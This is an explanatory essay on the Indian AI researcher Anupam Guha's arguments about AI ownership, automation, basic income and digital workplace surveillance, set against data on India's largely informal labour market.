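# Anupam Guha on AI, automation and labour in India

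## Who Anupam Guha is and how Indian employment is structured

Anupam Guha is an AI researcher who studies how AI affects workers, mainly in India, and an assistant professor at the Ashank Desai Centre for Policy Studies at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, a public engineering university. Guha's central claim is that AI's effect on jobs and wages depends on who owns it and who controls its use. This places the work in political economy, the study of how ownership, power and institutions determine who produces and who benefits.

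Most Indian workers do not have all three of the things that people debating AI and jobs often assume: an employer, a contract and some claim to benefits if the job ends. Guha's argument is hard to judge without knowing what working arrangements they do have.

### From computer vision to labour policy

Guha trained as a computer scientist. A personal page, *Anupam Guha*, last updated in December 2016, lists a master's degree from Georgia Tech (2010) and a doctorate, then in its final year, at the University of Maryland. The doctoral work combined computational linguistics, which uses software to process human language, with computer vision, which uses it to interpret images. It dealt with coreference, which means working out when two expressions, or a phrase and part of a picture, refer to the same thing.

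The papers Guha lists on *What am I working on*, a later page with entries up to 2024, belong to the same line of research. The 2013 and 2014 papers are about how a machine, including a humanoid robot, could interpret what people do with their hands. A 2016 paper is about identifying paintings from written descriptions, and a 2017 paper is about whether software can infer what happens between the panels of a comic.

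Guha has built language and vision systems, and this background matters most when Guha makes technical judgments, such as whether software can read a worker's emotions. It matters less for forecasts of job losses, which depend on wages, investment and law as much as on what the machines can do.

Guha's funding reflects the move to labour. From February 2021 to January 2024, Guha held a seed grant of 2 million rupees for "A Study in Intelligence: Mapping the Impact of AI on Indian Labour". Two smaller projects, of 600,000 rupees each, covered public trust in AI and a Mozilla programme on responsible computing in India. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras also lists Guha as an associate faculty fellow in *Anupam Guha*, a profile on its website.

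Guha's publication list has one peer-reviewed item on labour, a 2021 workshop paper with Satyam Mohla and Bishnupriya Bagh on how the AI industry affects women and men differently, and nothing newer. Guha has made arguments about workers mostly in talks, interviews and one essay.

### The public record

The earliest dated item is a seminar on 6 February 2018 at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy in New Delhi, a research institute under the Ministry of Finance. In the abstract, Guha (2018) wrote that AI could take Indian labour in different directions. A two-part video interview with the news site Newsclick probably dates from the same year. In the first part, *Artificial Intelligence*, Guha and Purkayastha, Newsclick's editor-in-chief, discussed whether AI is a political issue as well as a technical one.

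Guha returned to the institute on 15 January 2019 to give a talk called *Critique of and Alternatives to the Extractive Imagination of AI*. Guha (2019) now challenged critics of AI as well as its promoters, for reasons tied to the argument about ownership.

*Labour and Artificial Intelligence* also carries a January 2019 date on the website of gotcha!, a company that reposted it. Guha probably wrote the essay earlier, since the byline still places Guha at the University of Maryland and the newest reports and papers it cites are from 2017. Its predictions about driverless cars and office work therefore probably reflect Guha's views in about 2017.

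The pandemic turned Guha's attention to surveillance at work. On 30 May 2020 the podcast producer Suno India held a webinar on the subject and turned it into a three-part series, *Future of Labour Post COVID-19*. Guha was the guest in the last part. On 9 April 2021 the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, hosted a conversation with Guha about a new academic paper, *The Automated Workplace: Digital Taylorism in India*. The Leaflet, a legal news site, reported on the conversation and quoted it at length.

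Guha has also spoken to wider audiences, though many of the recordings are undated. In English, Guha gave two winter-school lectures at IIITB, an information technology institute, on AI and the limits of ethics as a way of governing it, and joined a panel on the digital economy at the Indian School of Business. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a Hindi podcast from the news site The Quint paired Guha with a graphic designer to discuss the threat to creative work and whether India needs an AI policy. It ran under two titles, *Should We Be Worried About ChatGPT and DALL-E?* and *We Are Worried About The Wrong AI*. On a Bangla podcast, *The Coffee House Experience*, Guha discussed AI, labour and public policy in a mixture of Bangla and English.

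These items differ a good deal in how much of Guha's reasoning they preserve. The essay is available in full. The seminars, the Newsclick interview, the 2020 podcast, the 2021 conversation and the later lectures and panels exist as recordings, but the only written versions of the seminars are abstracts, in which Guha states his conclusions and gives few of the steps towards them. The written description of the 2020 podcast is by Suno India and covers all three guests. *The Automated Workplace* is the least well documented, because Guha names it as a research topic but does not list it among his publications. Its argument is public only through the recorded conversation and The Leaflet's report.

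The dates matter too. Guha set out the core of the argument between 2018 and 2021, before chatbots came into everyday use.

### How Indians earn a living

India's main official source on jobs is the Periodic Labour Force Survey, a government household survey. Mahajan, Sharma and colleagues used it in *India's Jobs in Transition* to map employment from 2018 to 2025 and found that the number of people in work had grown. It is harder to establish what sort of work they have.

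The journalist T.N. Ninan described the makeup of India's workforce in a lecture in New Delhi in March 2024. In *Work and Wages*, he estimates that close to half of all workers, some 250 million people, are in agriculture, and close to a quarter draw a regular salary. The rest are self-employed, do casual labour by the day or work on contract. They include construction workers, street vendors, drivers, security guards, domestic workers, and people who work at power looms and in diamond-cutting shops. These are round numbers from a lecture more than two years ago, but the proportions are unlikely to have changed much.

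A regular salary doesn't guarantee a secure job. Ninan put the organised sector, meaning establishments with at least 20 workers, at about 17% of the workforce. It consists of roughly 76 million members of the employees' provident fund, a retirement savings scheme, and another 10 million people in government service. If close to 25% of workers have a salary, then about three in ten of them work without the protection of an organised-sector job.

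The figures do not quite agree. Ninan also said that about 58% of a working-age population of a billion people works, which makes 580 million workers. But if 86 million organised workers are 17% of the total, the total is nearer 500 million. With the larger total, the organised share is about 15%. Either way, around five in six workers are outside the organised workforce.

Most of those five are in informal work, without a secure contract, social security or effective protection under labour law. Informal workers include farmers on small plots and labourers whom contractors hire each morning, and can include salaried shop assistants without a written contract. *India's fragmented landscape of AI regulation and governance* (Roy and Das Sarma, 2025) also describes Indian employment as mostly informal, and made up largely of self-employment and casual jobs. It draws on the International Labour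 Organization's *India Employment Report 2024*, which found that the real wages of regular workers had stagnated or fallen, and that women accounted for much of the rise in self-employment and unpaid family work.

However, contributing membership of the provident fund rose from about 45 million to 75.6 million in a few years, and Ninan estimated that at the current pace half of all non-farm workers could belong to it within five to seven years. Ninan also warned that the fund's data are partly contradictory, and some of the growth may come from employers registering jobs that already existed.

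### Why unemployment is low and good jobs are scarce

At the time of Ninan's lecture, the government put unemployment below 3%. The Centre for Monitoring Indian Economy, a private research firm using a different definition, put it closer to 7%. Even 7% sounds tolerable for a country with so many poor workers, because of how the rate is calculated. It is the number of people who are looking for work and have none, divided by everyone who is working or looking. This excludes people who have given up looking and counts people with a few hours of badly paid work as employed.

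The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. By Ninan's figures, 580 million people were at work, so a 3% rate amounts to about 18 million jobseekers. He estimated that some 70 million others had stopped looking over the previous couple of decades, as the share of working-age people in work fell from around 65% to 58%. If all of them started looking again and found nothing, the rate would rise to about 13% even if no existing jobs disappeared.

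Indian farming also has surplus workers. China's farms produce two and a half times as much as India's with 175 million workers, compared with India's 250 million, and Ninan thought that up to 100 million people could leave Indian farms over time with no loss of output. They stay because they have no other jobs to go to, and they share work that fewer people could do, along with the income from it. Ninan added this surplus to the people who have dropped out and the women in unpaid work, and estimated that as many as 200 million people could be working, or working more productively, if suitable jobs existed. That is about eleven times the number of jobseekers counted in the official unemployment rate.

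In practice, people need savings or a family income to remain openly unemployed, which is why Ninan thought the official unemployment rate mostly captures educated people, who can wait for a proper job. The International Labour Organization's report found high and rising unemployment among highly educated young Indians, which fits his view. Poorer people take whatever work there is. By Ninan's account, most workers in the uncertain middle of the labour market earn less than the minimum wage, and even the minimum is below a living wage. In Delhi the minimum was about 17,500 rupees a month, while a living wage for an average family was roughly 25,000.

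Migration has eased some of this. Ninan cited a house-builder near Chennai, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, who paid workers from Bihar, in the poorer north, 850 rupees a day when local workers would have cost 1,100. Many such migrants earn several times what they would at home. But people who leave farming have mostly gone into other informal work, not into factories as farm workers did in other industrialising countries.

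Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. It can eliminate existing jobs, and it can also mean that a new factory opens with far fewer jobs than a similar one would once have had. Ninan gave the second effect as one reason to doubt that manufacturing will absorb India's surplus farm labour, and Roy and Das Sarma report that production in India has come to need more capital and skill and fewer workers. For a country in this position, the jobs that are never created may matter as much as the layoffs. They are also harder to see, because nobody is laid off and the unemployment rate may not change.

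### Newer kinds of work

In gig work, a digital platform assigns and pays for work by the task, usually without classifying the worker as an employee. Food delivery and ride-hailing are familiar examples. Roy and Das Sarma, citing earlier research, treat gig work as an extension of informal work because platforms recruit from the same large pool of young people without secure jobs. The number of gig workers is growing. In The Tribune's *CeRAI calls for human-centric AI in gig work*, CeRAI analyst Omir Kumar cited projections of more than 23.5 million blue-collar gig workers by 2029–30. The projections came from outside CeRAI, and Kumar used them to show the size of the sector when presenting the centre's study of the software that manages gig workers.

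Nobody has a good count of India's gig workers today. UNDP's *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (2025) credits the Code on Wages of 2019 and the Code on Social Security of 2020 with introducing definitions for gig workers, but The Wire's *India's Data Workers* points out that they remain invisible in the country's statistics. By contrast, Singapore included gig workers in its 2023 labour force survey, and Australia has added a category for platform workers.

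The same gap affects data annotation, the labelling, transcribing, recording or rating of data so that developers can train AI systems on it. In an example from Outlook Business' *The Inference*, a camera on a car records hours of footage, and a person then has to distinguish lane markings from everything else. The Periodic Labour Force Survey sorts jobs by a 2015 list of occupations whose nearest entry is "data entry clerks", a category for traditional clerical work, so a person who labels medical scans for an AI company has no obvious place on the list.

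Many of these annotators have university degrees, according to Roy and Das Sarma, although the tasks are repetitive and use little of what a degree teaches. They come from the group with the highest open unemployment, and they count as employed once they take this work.

The government's usual answer to the shortage of good jobs is skilling, the Indian policy term for training workers so that they can find or keep jobs. The IndiaAI Mission, a national programme approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.3 billion, has a training arm called FutureSkills. Training can help a person compete for a good job, but whether it adds to the number of good jobs depends on what employers do. With up to 200 million people underused, the shortage of good jobs is a bigger constraint than a lack of training.

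## Who owns AI and who gains from it

Employers decide how many good jobs there are, and AI may give them the option of producing the same amount with fewer people. Guha thinks the result for workers depends on who owns the technology. The essay that gotcha! reposted contains most of his reasoning about basic income and the alternative. He attacks other critics of AI in a few dense sentences of the 2019 seminar abstract.

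### From inevitability to ownership

Guha (2019) begins with how companies sell AI, describing a "narrative of inevitability" in which businesses offer "AI solutions" and few people ask what the AI consists of or whether the problem is technical at all. This is solutionism, which means treating a social or political problem as if a product could solve it. Suppose a state government buys software to predict which children will drop out of school. If children leave because their families need the wages, more accurate predictions will not address the cause.

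Guha disputes that the social outcome of AI is already settled, though he does not deny that the technology is coming. Guha (2018) wrote that India could not avoid the choice AI presents, and criticised both people who dismiss AI and technocrats who are enamoured of it. The same technology could destroy a large share of Indian jobs or raise productivity enough to emancipate workers.

Guha calls current social relations "extractive". The abstract does not define the word, but given the essay, it most likely means that the owners of land, machines and platforms collect much of what other people's work produces. He argues that people who take this arrangement for granted can imagine AI only as an accelerant, which speeds up what firms already do, or as property, which its owner can charge others for using. Either way, the people who are already ahead gain most, and Guha expects insecure work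 to become permanent.

In the worst case Guha's essay describes, a few monopolies own vast assets managed by AI, everyone else rents, and capital has little need for labour. Guha calls this "neo-feudalism", a term he takes from futurists. Morozov, in *Critique of Neofeudal Reason*, complains that left and right have converged on this description, and that the left now struggles to distinguish itself from the right.

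Guha's argument can do without the label, and I think it can do without mass unemployment too.

Resnikoff argues in *Contesting the Idea of Progress* that employers have mostly used mechanisation to turn good jobs into bad ones rather than abolish them. If so, the essay's forecast of a "mass extinction" of repetitive jobs is wrong, but it still matters who decides how to break up a job.

There is good evidence that ownership of AI is concentrated. The Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its Economic Survey, finds that advanced models increasingly require capital, computing power, data and energy that only a few firms can secure. Those firms may not keep all the gains, since competition could pass some on to users as lower prices.

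### Guha's objection to AI ethics

Guha argues that researchers who study bias and transparency in AI leave out power and ownership. They examine AI systems as companies use them now, and ask whether a system treats some groups worse than others or whether anyone can see how it reaches a decision. He says this approach legitimises solutionism and shifts the blame for social problems onto technology.

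A hiring tool shows what he probably means, though the example is not his. Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Current AI Challenges to the Future(s) of Work* mentions systems that learn to reject women who apply for engineering jobs. An obvious fix is to adjust the software until men and women pass at similar rates, but this assumes that software should screen applicants and that the employer alone should set the terms. It also lets the firm blame the software and leave the workplace unchanged, even though such tools often learn from people's past hiring decisions.

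Guha developed the point in two lectures on 10 December 2019. According to IIITB's *CITAPP Winter School Program*, the first covered the technology and the standards for governing it, and the second placed debates about ethics within political economy, labour and economic rights. His biography in the programme says he was drawn to policy partly because people mostly viewed AI in terms of fairness, accountability and transparency, "instead of say, labour and capital".

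There is still a good case for work on bias. A woman rejected by a hiring tool this month cannot wait for the ownership of AI to change, and a publicly owned employer can use a biased tool as easily as a private one. Democratic control also depends on transparency, because citizens need to be able to inspect a system in order to govern it.

Some of this work also looks well beyond the software, to questions of power at work. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence in Indian workplaces* warns that personnel data can lead employers to treat reasonable accommodations as a cost, can weaken collective representation, and can produce decisions at odds with laws on minimum wages and equal pay. Guha does not ignore the field either. *Theory*, a set of notes by gyanl, a student on Guha's 2020 course at IIT Bombay, lists a paper by Vidushi Marda on social and ethical problems in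 a system's data, its model and the policy around it. Guha's objection is sound against people who consider only bias, but it does not justify ignoring the subject.

### Cash, robot taxes and data as property

Both seminar abstracts call universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, and robot taxes "band-aid measures". Only the essay gives reasons, and it gives them only for UBI. Guha's main objection is that UBI leaves control of production with an ever smaller group. He also thinks it gives up on most people, who would have enough to consume but no chance of social mobility, and that it does nothing about the scarcity that markets create when machines could produce plenty. He limits the criticism to UBI "in a trivial form", so he does not rule out cash payments as one part of a larger programme.

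This is a familiar dispute on the left. Frase quotes the sociologist Daniel Zamora, who calls UBI an "ideological capitulation" to neoliberalism.

A robot tax is a tax on automation. Mahroum (2018), in *The AI Debate We Need*, credits the idea to Mady Delvaux of the European Parliament and notes that Bill Gates later endorsed it. The economist Robert Shiller thought it worth considering because automation imposes costs on others. Guha's essay mentions the tax only as a way to fund UBI. His argument implies that the tax is a weak remedy because it gives the state a share of the owner's gain but still lets the owner decide what to automate.

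In *A Tax on Robots*, Varoufakis (2024) rejects a robot tax as unwieldy and proposes a dividend instead. Large technology companies would issue new shares to a public trust, which would pay the returns to everyone. This is closer to Guha's position than the tax is, because the public would own some of the capital. However, a small shareholding would still give the public little say in how a company uses AI.

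Cash payments have considerable advantages in India, though. Most workers there have no secure contract, and a universal payment reaches street vendors and farm labourers without requiring proof of employment. It can also strengthen their bargaining position by letting them turn down the worst-paid work. Most poor Indians already work and would probably continue to, whereas Guha pictures recipients who no longer have a place in the economy.

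The cost of a universal basic income (UBI) is a harder problem. Paying 1,000 rupees a month to each of India's billion working-age people would cost 12 trillion rupees a year, and each person would get about 6% of the Delhi minimum wage. Basis Point Insight's *From NYAY to AI* identifies cost and the country's federal structure as the two main difficulties with UBI in India.

Guha's 2019 talk also challenged the idea of data as property, but the abstract does not include his reasons. A recent case suggests one possible objection. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* describes a garment factory in Karur where 60 of 200 workers wear cameras. One man irons clothes for six to eight hours with a camera on his forehead and earns about 10,000 rupees a month on top of his wages. The firm can copy the footage, sell it and train machines on it long after it has paid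 him.

Bhattacharya (2026) writes in *Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* that some garment workers in Gurugram got little or no extra pay for similar recordings. Property rights might have helped them demand a fee. But a worker who sells a recording outright, much like the man in Karur, gets a payment now and no claim on what the buyer builds. One person also has little bargaining power when a firm can film someone else. Continuing royalties or collective ownership would partly answer this objection.

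India's industry department has suggested a similar trade for creative work. The Regulatory Review's *Why India Needs a Concrete AI Policy Framework* (2026) reports that the proposal would let AI companies use copyrighted works without restriction if they paid creators a minimum compensation. The companies would own the resulting models.

### One firm under five arrangements

These remedies are easier to compare with an example, whose figures are invented and do not come from Guha. A firm employs 100 people at 20,000 rupees a month each, so its monthly wage bill is 2 million rupees. It adopts software that costs 200,000 rupees a month and halves the labour it needs for the same output. If it dismisses 50 people, it saves 1 million rupees a month in wages and is 800,000 rupees a month better off after paying for the software.

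| Arrangement | The 50 people the firm could dismiss | The other 50 | The owner, per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private ownership alone | No wage | 20,000 rupees each | Gains 800,000 rupees |
| Robot tax of half the gain, paid to those dismissed | 8,000 rupees each | 20,000 rupees each | Gains 400,000 rupees |
| UBI from the same tax, in a town of 400 adults | 1,000 rupees each | 21,000 rupees each | Gains 400,000 rupees |
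| Half the hours at the same pay | 20,000 rupees each | 20,000 rupees each | Loses 200,000 rupees |
| Public ownership | Depends on the public owner | Depends on the public owner | The public has up to 800,000 rupees to allocate |

The robot tax replaces 40% of the lost wages. If the government set it above 16,000 rupees a month for each job removed, the firm would have no reason to automate, so there would be no gain to share. UBI divides the same money among all 400 adults, so each person gets much less. Paying all of them the old wage would cost 8 million rupees a month, ten times what the firm gains.

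Shorter hours come closest to what Guha seems to mean by liberating labour, since everyone keeps a job and an income but works half as many hours. But the owner still pays the full wage bill and also pays for the software. Few owners would agree to that voluntarily, so workers would need a law or a strong union.

Indian unions are not well placed to win it. National Herald's *‘Artificial’ intelligence and ‘natural’ greed* says they have opposed the new labour codes but have not yet engaged with new technology. It also quotes a 2025 workers' pamphlet, according to which only 18% of Suzuki's 34,918 workers are permanent. Guha's essay used Maruti Suzuki as an example of automation, with one robot for every four workers at two factories.

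Supporters of market-led adoption would object that the example holds output fixed. If the firm cuts its prices and sales double, it needs all 100 workers again. Carnegie India reports a version of this argument from an interviewee, who says people feared that computers would eliminate clerical work, but India's IT industry followed, with better-paid jobs. Autor (2024) adds in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI could let more workers do tasks that now require scarce expertise.

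That can happen, but workers may wait a long time for it. The News Minute's *Will AI destroy jobs?* quotes the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo on the Industrial Revolution, when real blue-collar wages in Britain almost halved between 1755 and 1802 and did not return to their 1755 level until 1820. The IT industry is also a less reassuring precedent than it was, because large Indian IT companies have taken more than 50,000 people off their rolls, according to National Herald.

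Low wages should slow automation in India, because replacing a low-paid worker saves little. Basis Point Insight's *The Case For a Robot Tax* argues that this protection may not hold, since AI companies may at first sell below cost to win a large market. Firms could then automate jobs even for very small gains in productivity.

### AI as a public good

Guha's alternative is to treat AI as a public good. The essay calls for large, publicly funded and distributed AI research, "AI public-works", AI-centred education and international cooperation. Guha asks whether democratic institutions or corporate shareholders will control production, and says that AI could "liberate labour" under the right arrangements. The 2018 abstract also predicts large gains in productivity and logistics, which a radical national policy could distribute.

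Economists call something a "public good" if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. AI fits this definition only in part. A trained model is easy to copy, but running it takes chips and electricity, and its owner can easily refuse access. Guha seems to mean that the public should own AI and direct its use, which is a political choice and not a property of the technology.

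The essay does not specify what AI public works would be. In NewsClick's *AI*, an IT worker adds their own details to Guha's proposal, suggesting uses in farming, water supply, healthcare and the routing of subsidised grain. The writer would have co-operatives or state-owned companies develop the systems, and would stop firms from profiting from datasets built on public material unless they made the datasets openly available. Elsewhere on the left, Elrod's *Fully Automated Luxury Socialism* (2018) also argued for a new public sector, at a time when support for UBI was growing in Silicon Valley.

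Public ownership would not by itself protect workers from the state as an employer. In the example, a public owner could dismiss the same 50 people and spend the 800,000 rupees on something else. It could also monitor staff as closely as a private firm does. Workers might find it harder to get redress, because the government that employs them also writes and enforces labour law.

The Indian state already uses digital systems in ways that worry people who study them. Sakina Dhorajiwala of LibTech India, a group that works on accountability in public programmes, spoke at the winter school where Guha lectured. She discussed social security schemes that depend on machines and what happens to people when the machines fail. According to the notes on Guha's course, Delhi police used facial recognition at a political rally to look for "miscreants".

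Guha would presumably answer that he asks for democratic control, not just state ownership. The Leaflet's *How does AI-surveillance at the workplace affect workers?* reports that the 2021 discussion with him also stressed democratic oversight of AI. But the essay and abstracts do not specify who would exercise that control. A national parliament is far removed from daily work in a bus depot or a hospital ward, so protecting workers there under public ownership would probably require independent unions, a regulator separate from the employer, and a right for workers to challenge how managers use AI.

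### Indian policy since 2018

In 2018, between Guha's two seminars, the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, published the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which Guha later assigned to his students. According to The Wire, the strategy links data annotation to new kinds of work and discusses a "National AI Marketplace" that would include data work. A marketplace presupposes that data is something to buy and sell, a premise Guha questioned in 2019.

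The government has since put public money into AI. The Week's *How Mumbai is fast emerging as India's AI capital* (2025) describes an ambitious plan for Indian models and computing infrastructure. This meets part of Guha's demand for public funding, but the aim is to build national capacity, which is separate from giving workers or citizens control. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026) finds that policy has consistently promoted domestic innovation and avoided regulating in advance where that might hold the industry back.

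Guha's phrase "public good" has become common. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on digital policy, reports in *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI And The Myth Of Ungovernability* that technology companies, lobbyists and policymakers all talked about AI as a public good at the 2026 AI Impact Summit. It found that evidence, specifics and the affected communities were missing.

The main rival proposal is "pro-worker AI", whose supporters want companies to build tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. ICRIER's *Artificial Intelligence and policy choices for enabling AI* (2025) records a November 2025 webinar at which Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist associated with the idea, spoke about AI and job creation, with India's chief economic adviser as discussant. In October 2026, IANS's *AI discussion should focus on ‘pro-worker’ systems to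 avoid widening inequality* (2026) reported on a paper that urged the industry to shift to such tools.

Some proposals rely more on the state. The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India’s Industrial Strategy* predicts that experienced workers will earn more with AI while many young people end up in gig work. It proposes that government moderate the speed and extent of adoption. IT for Change's *There's no ghost in the machine* calls for public financing of decent platform work and for limits on the algorithms that manage workers.

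These plans are easier to carry out than Guha's because a government can start with subsidies, purchasing rules and regulation, without changing ownership. But the same technology can often either help workers or replace them. Footage from a garment factory could be used to train new tailors or a robot, and at present the factory's owner and its customers choose which. A pro-worker policy would have to give someone else a say in that choice, which would bring it somewhat closer to Guha's position.

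## Monitoring workers with AI

Employers decide how closely to watch their workers, as well as how many to employ. Guha calls detailed digital monitoring "digital Taylorism". He says employers use it to frighten workers and that it has nothing to do with productivity. Later research in Indian offices and warehouses confirms that monitoring frightens workers, but also suggests that some employers get more work out of them by using it.

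### Scientific management old and new

Taylorism is named after Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who published *The Principles of Scientific Management* in 1911. Under his system, a manager breaks a job into small steps, times each one, works out the fastest method and makes everyone follow it. Taylor promised that output would rise without anyone working longer or harder, so employers and workers would have no reason to fight. *Data-driven Management and Taylorist Fantasies* (Chakramakkil Sathian, 2024) contrasts this promise with Harry Braverman's 1974 argument that measurement in early offices mainly shifted control from clerks to managers.

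Guha discussed his paper on the subject with the Internet Freedom Foundation in April 2021. According to The Leaflet, he said that factory workers had largely managed themselves before Taylorism, and that professional managers then ran the floor like an army barracks. He said workers accepted this because their bosses were already arbitrary and a measure of their work would give them a figure to bargain with. However, moulders at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts went on strike in 1911 over being timed with a stopwatch.

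Still, a good measure of work can protect a worker from a manager who has favourites. Guha complains that digital monitoring brings back the discipline without a fair measure.

Guha says the idea returned in the 2000s, especially in business process outsourcing, the industry that runs call centres and back offices for other companies. In *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, Rani and Williams likewise treat many of today's tools as a continuation of older workplace surveillance.

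### From call centres to the home

Guha described monitoring as developing in stages. Outsourcing firms first recorded what staff did and when they left their cubicles or sat down. Facial recognition followed as monitoring moved from the edges of the company to the inside. More invasive biometric systems, which measure the body, came next, and finally software said to detect emotions.

The stages overlap, since facial recognition is biometric, and employers do not have to go through them in order. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, reports that the city of Madurai used face detection to record its sanitation workers' attendance. It also mentions plans at the IT company Tech Mahindra to make facial-recognition attendance mandatory.

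During the pandemic, employers extended workplace monitoring into people's homes. A 33-year-old IT worker in the University of Bath's *No space, no power, no support* described a system that counted his working hours, logged the websites he visited and automatically messaged his manager about lapses. Some employers wanted proof of power cuts, which are routine in India.

Guha had taken up the subject in May 2020, in the webinar that became a podcast series. Internet Freedom Foundation's *Webinar Series* (2020), which announced the event, mentions gig workers' temperature checks and employers who asked staff to install contact-tracing apps. In its description of the series, Suno India also asks who owns the data and whether employers will use it to replace workers with machines. The second question has since become practical. Factory workers in India are resisting head cameras like those at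 the Karur garment factory, as Yadav reports in *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* (2026).

### Emotion detection

Guha was bluntest about the last stage, in which some companies claim their software can identify employees who are irritable or who are going to harass a colleague. He called this pseudoscience and fraud, and said that no AI can tell what a person feels.

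The research mostly supports him. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed many studies of facial expressions and concluded that faces are an unreliable guide to emotion. People scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. So even when a camera correctly detects a scowl, the person may not be angry.

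"Fraud" goes further than this, because it implies that vendors know their products do not work. "No AI" is also too strong, since software can do somewhat better than chance in some settings. But that is not enough to justify acting against an employee. In an invented example, 10 people in a company of 1,000 will harass a colleague, and software correctly classifies 90% of them and 90% of everyone else. It flags 9 of the 10 and 99 of the other 990, so eleven of every twelve people it flags would never have harassed anyone.

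European lawmakers reached a conclusion close to Guha's. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work from faces, voices or other biometric data, and the Act cites doubts about the science as one reason. The ban exempts medical and safety uses and does not cover software that infers mood from the text of emails.

### Fear, effort and productivity

Guha called digital Taylorism "an arbitrary terror mechanism" that keeps employees "constantly jumpy". Manokha, at the University of Oxford, makes the related argument that digital monitoring turns the workplace into a true panopticon for the first time. The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates assume that someone is always watching them.

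Guha did not deny that some firms report higher productivity or profit. He said these gains come from workers being more strained, more exploited and more wary of speaking out. If so, monitoring does affect productivity, at least as firms usually measure it.

The disagreement is partly about what productivity means. In this example, which uses invented figures rather than Guha's, a packer handles 100 parcels an hour for eight hours. An hour's work at that pace is one unit of effort, and working 20% faster is assumed to take 30% more effort.

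| Change | Hours | Parcels per worker per day | Parcels per hour | Units of effort | Parcels per unit of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 800 | 100 | 8 | 100 |
| Longer day | 10 | 950 | 95 | 10 | 95 |
| Faster pace | 8 | 960 | 120 | 10.4 | 92 |
| Better layout | 8 | 960 | 120 | 8 | 120 |

The firm records hours and parcels but not effort, so its records can't distinguish a faster pace from a better layout, though the two are very different for the packer. Productivity usually means parcels per hour, and by that measure Guha is wrong about any workplace where monitoring speeds people up. He may well be right if it means getting more from the same effort, as Taylor promised.

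### An IT office and the warehouses

Chakramakkil Sathian's case study comes closest to what Guha described. It covers a Bengaluru IT services firm, given the pseudonym Merchador, and draws on interviews with its workers and others in the industry, including HR staff and union representatives. When staff moved to remote work, Merchador combined data from three programs into one performance score. One program logged time at the keyboard, another tracked the software bugs each person fixed, and the third recorded online courses. Bug-fixing made up 45% of the score, with 10 points for the number fixed on time and 35 for the client's comments.

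The score was a poor measure of the work. Reading guidelines or attending a meeting could register as idle time, so workers broke off to type meaningless commands. One project manager sat in a coffee shop while a program on his laptop moved the cursor. A worker called Radhika lost points because a client had misunderstood her fix. She went to the client and got the penalty reversed, but her manager reprimanded her for going. Managers could also influence the scores. They often gave easy bugs to workers who were falling behind, because a resignation mid-project could cost the manager a bonus.

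Merchador then fitted everyone's scores to a curve that put fixed shares of 10%, 10%, 60% and 20% into four groups, from top to bottom. In a unit of 50 people, ten land in the bottom group even if everybody improves. Before one man's contract ended, a manager told him, "You were doing fine, but your teammates were doing better."

Chakramakkil Sathian argues that the firm keeps such a bad system because this ranking gives it a list of people it can press to resign when business is slow, avoiding the legal formalities of layoffs. This supports Guha's point about arbitrariness, but suggests that the purpose is easy dismissals more than fear. The paper doesn't measure output or give the number of interviews, so its finding that monitoring reduced productivity depends on what workers said.

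In warehouses, the numbers measure the work much more directly. Nataraj, Taylor and Briken (2025), in *Technology and the Labour Process*, interviewed 74 workers near Bangalore, mainly from Amazon and Flipkart and their affiliates. One of the researchers also spent six weeks as an Amazon picker, fetching items from the shelves.

Workers scan a barcode at every step, which tracks the item and times the worker. At Amazon, pickers of small items had to collect 120 an hour, and packers had to finish 160. The gap between two scans counted as idle time. Amazon also wanted each worker to process an item in the first five minutes of a shift and another in the last two. Workers who fell short got feedback forms and then warning letters, the third of which was final.

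The fear is plain in the interviews. One picker spoke of running "like dogs" to meet the rate. The scanner causes only part of this fear. Everyone in the core warehouse jobs was on a one-month contract, mostly through an agency, so a manager could get rid of someone by not renewing it. Senior managers set the hourly rates once a year, and supervisors decided what to do about people who missed them.

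The counts could also be wrong. One picker received a message that he had processed 10 items in the past hour and was in the bottom quarter of the company. The figure was far too low because the system had not logged him off the previous day.

All 74 interviewees were men. Nataraj and colleagues did not compare output with and without monitoring, so their study does not show how much the firms gained, but the workers do describe the faster pace in the table. A company that demands 120 items an hour and dismisses people who miss the rate is using monitoring to raise output, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that monitoring has "nothing to do with productivity".

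Controlling the pace of work also takes little AI. The Bangalore warehouses had none of the robots found in some American and European ones, partly because labour is cheap. Barcodes, a clock and a ranking were enough.

### Chandigarh's tracking watches

The northern city of Chandigarh gave its field staff watches with satellite tracking, a microphone and a camera. When the scheme began in February 2020, The Tribune reported that the municipal commissioner wanted to end the misuse of manual attendance records and weed out "dummy workers". The city planned to rent about 4,000 watches for 1.8 million rupees a month, or 450 rupees each. Nagpur, which rented 8,000, paid 207 rupees each, according to The Wire.

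In November 2020 officials told The Tribune that the watches had curbed ghost employees and significantly improved attendance. This is hard to believe, because five months later many workers were not wearing them. Rana also reported in *Year on, GPS-enabled watches fail to serve MC purpose* that the city was not using the watches to calculate pay and that councillors had complained of wrong locations.

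Chandigarh made GPS watches compulsory for municipal staff in May 2021. The share of staff wearing them then rose from 55–60% to about 88%, Rana reported in *Now, 88 pc Chandigarh MC staff wear smart watches*. An audit report still warned of possible "ghost attendance", according to Rana's *Misuse of GPS watches meant to track Chandigarh MC employees*.

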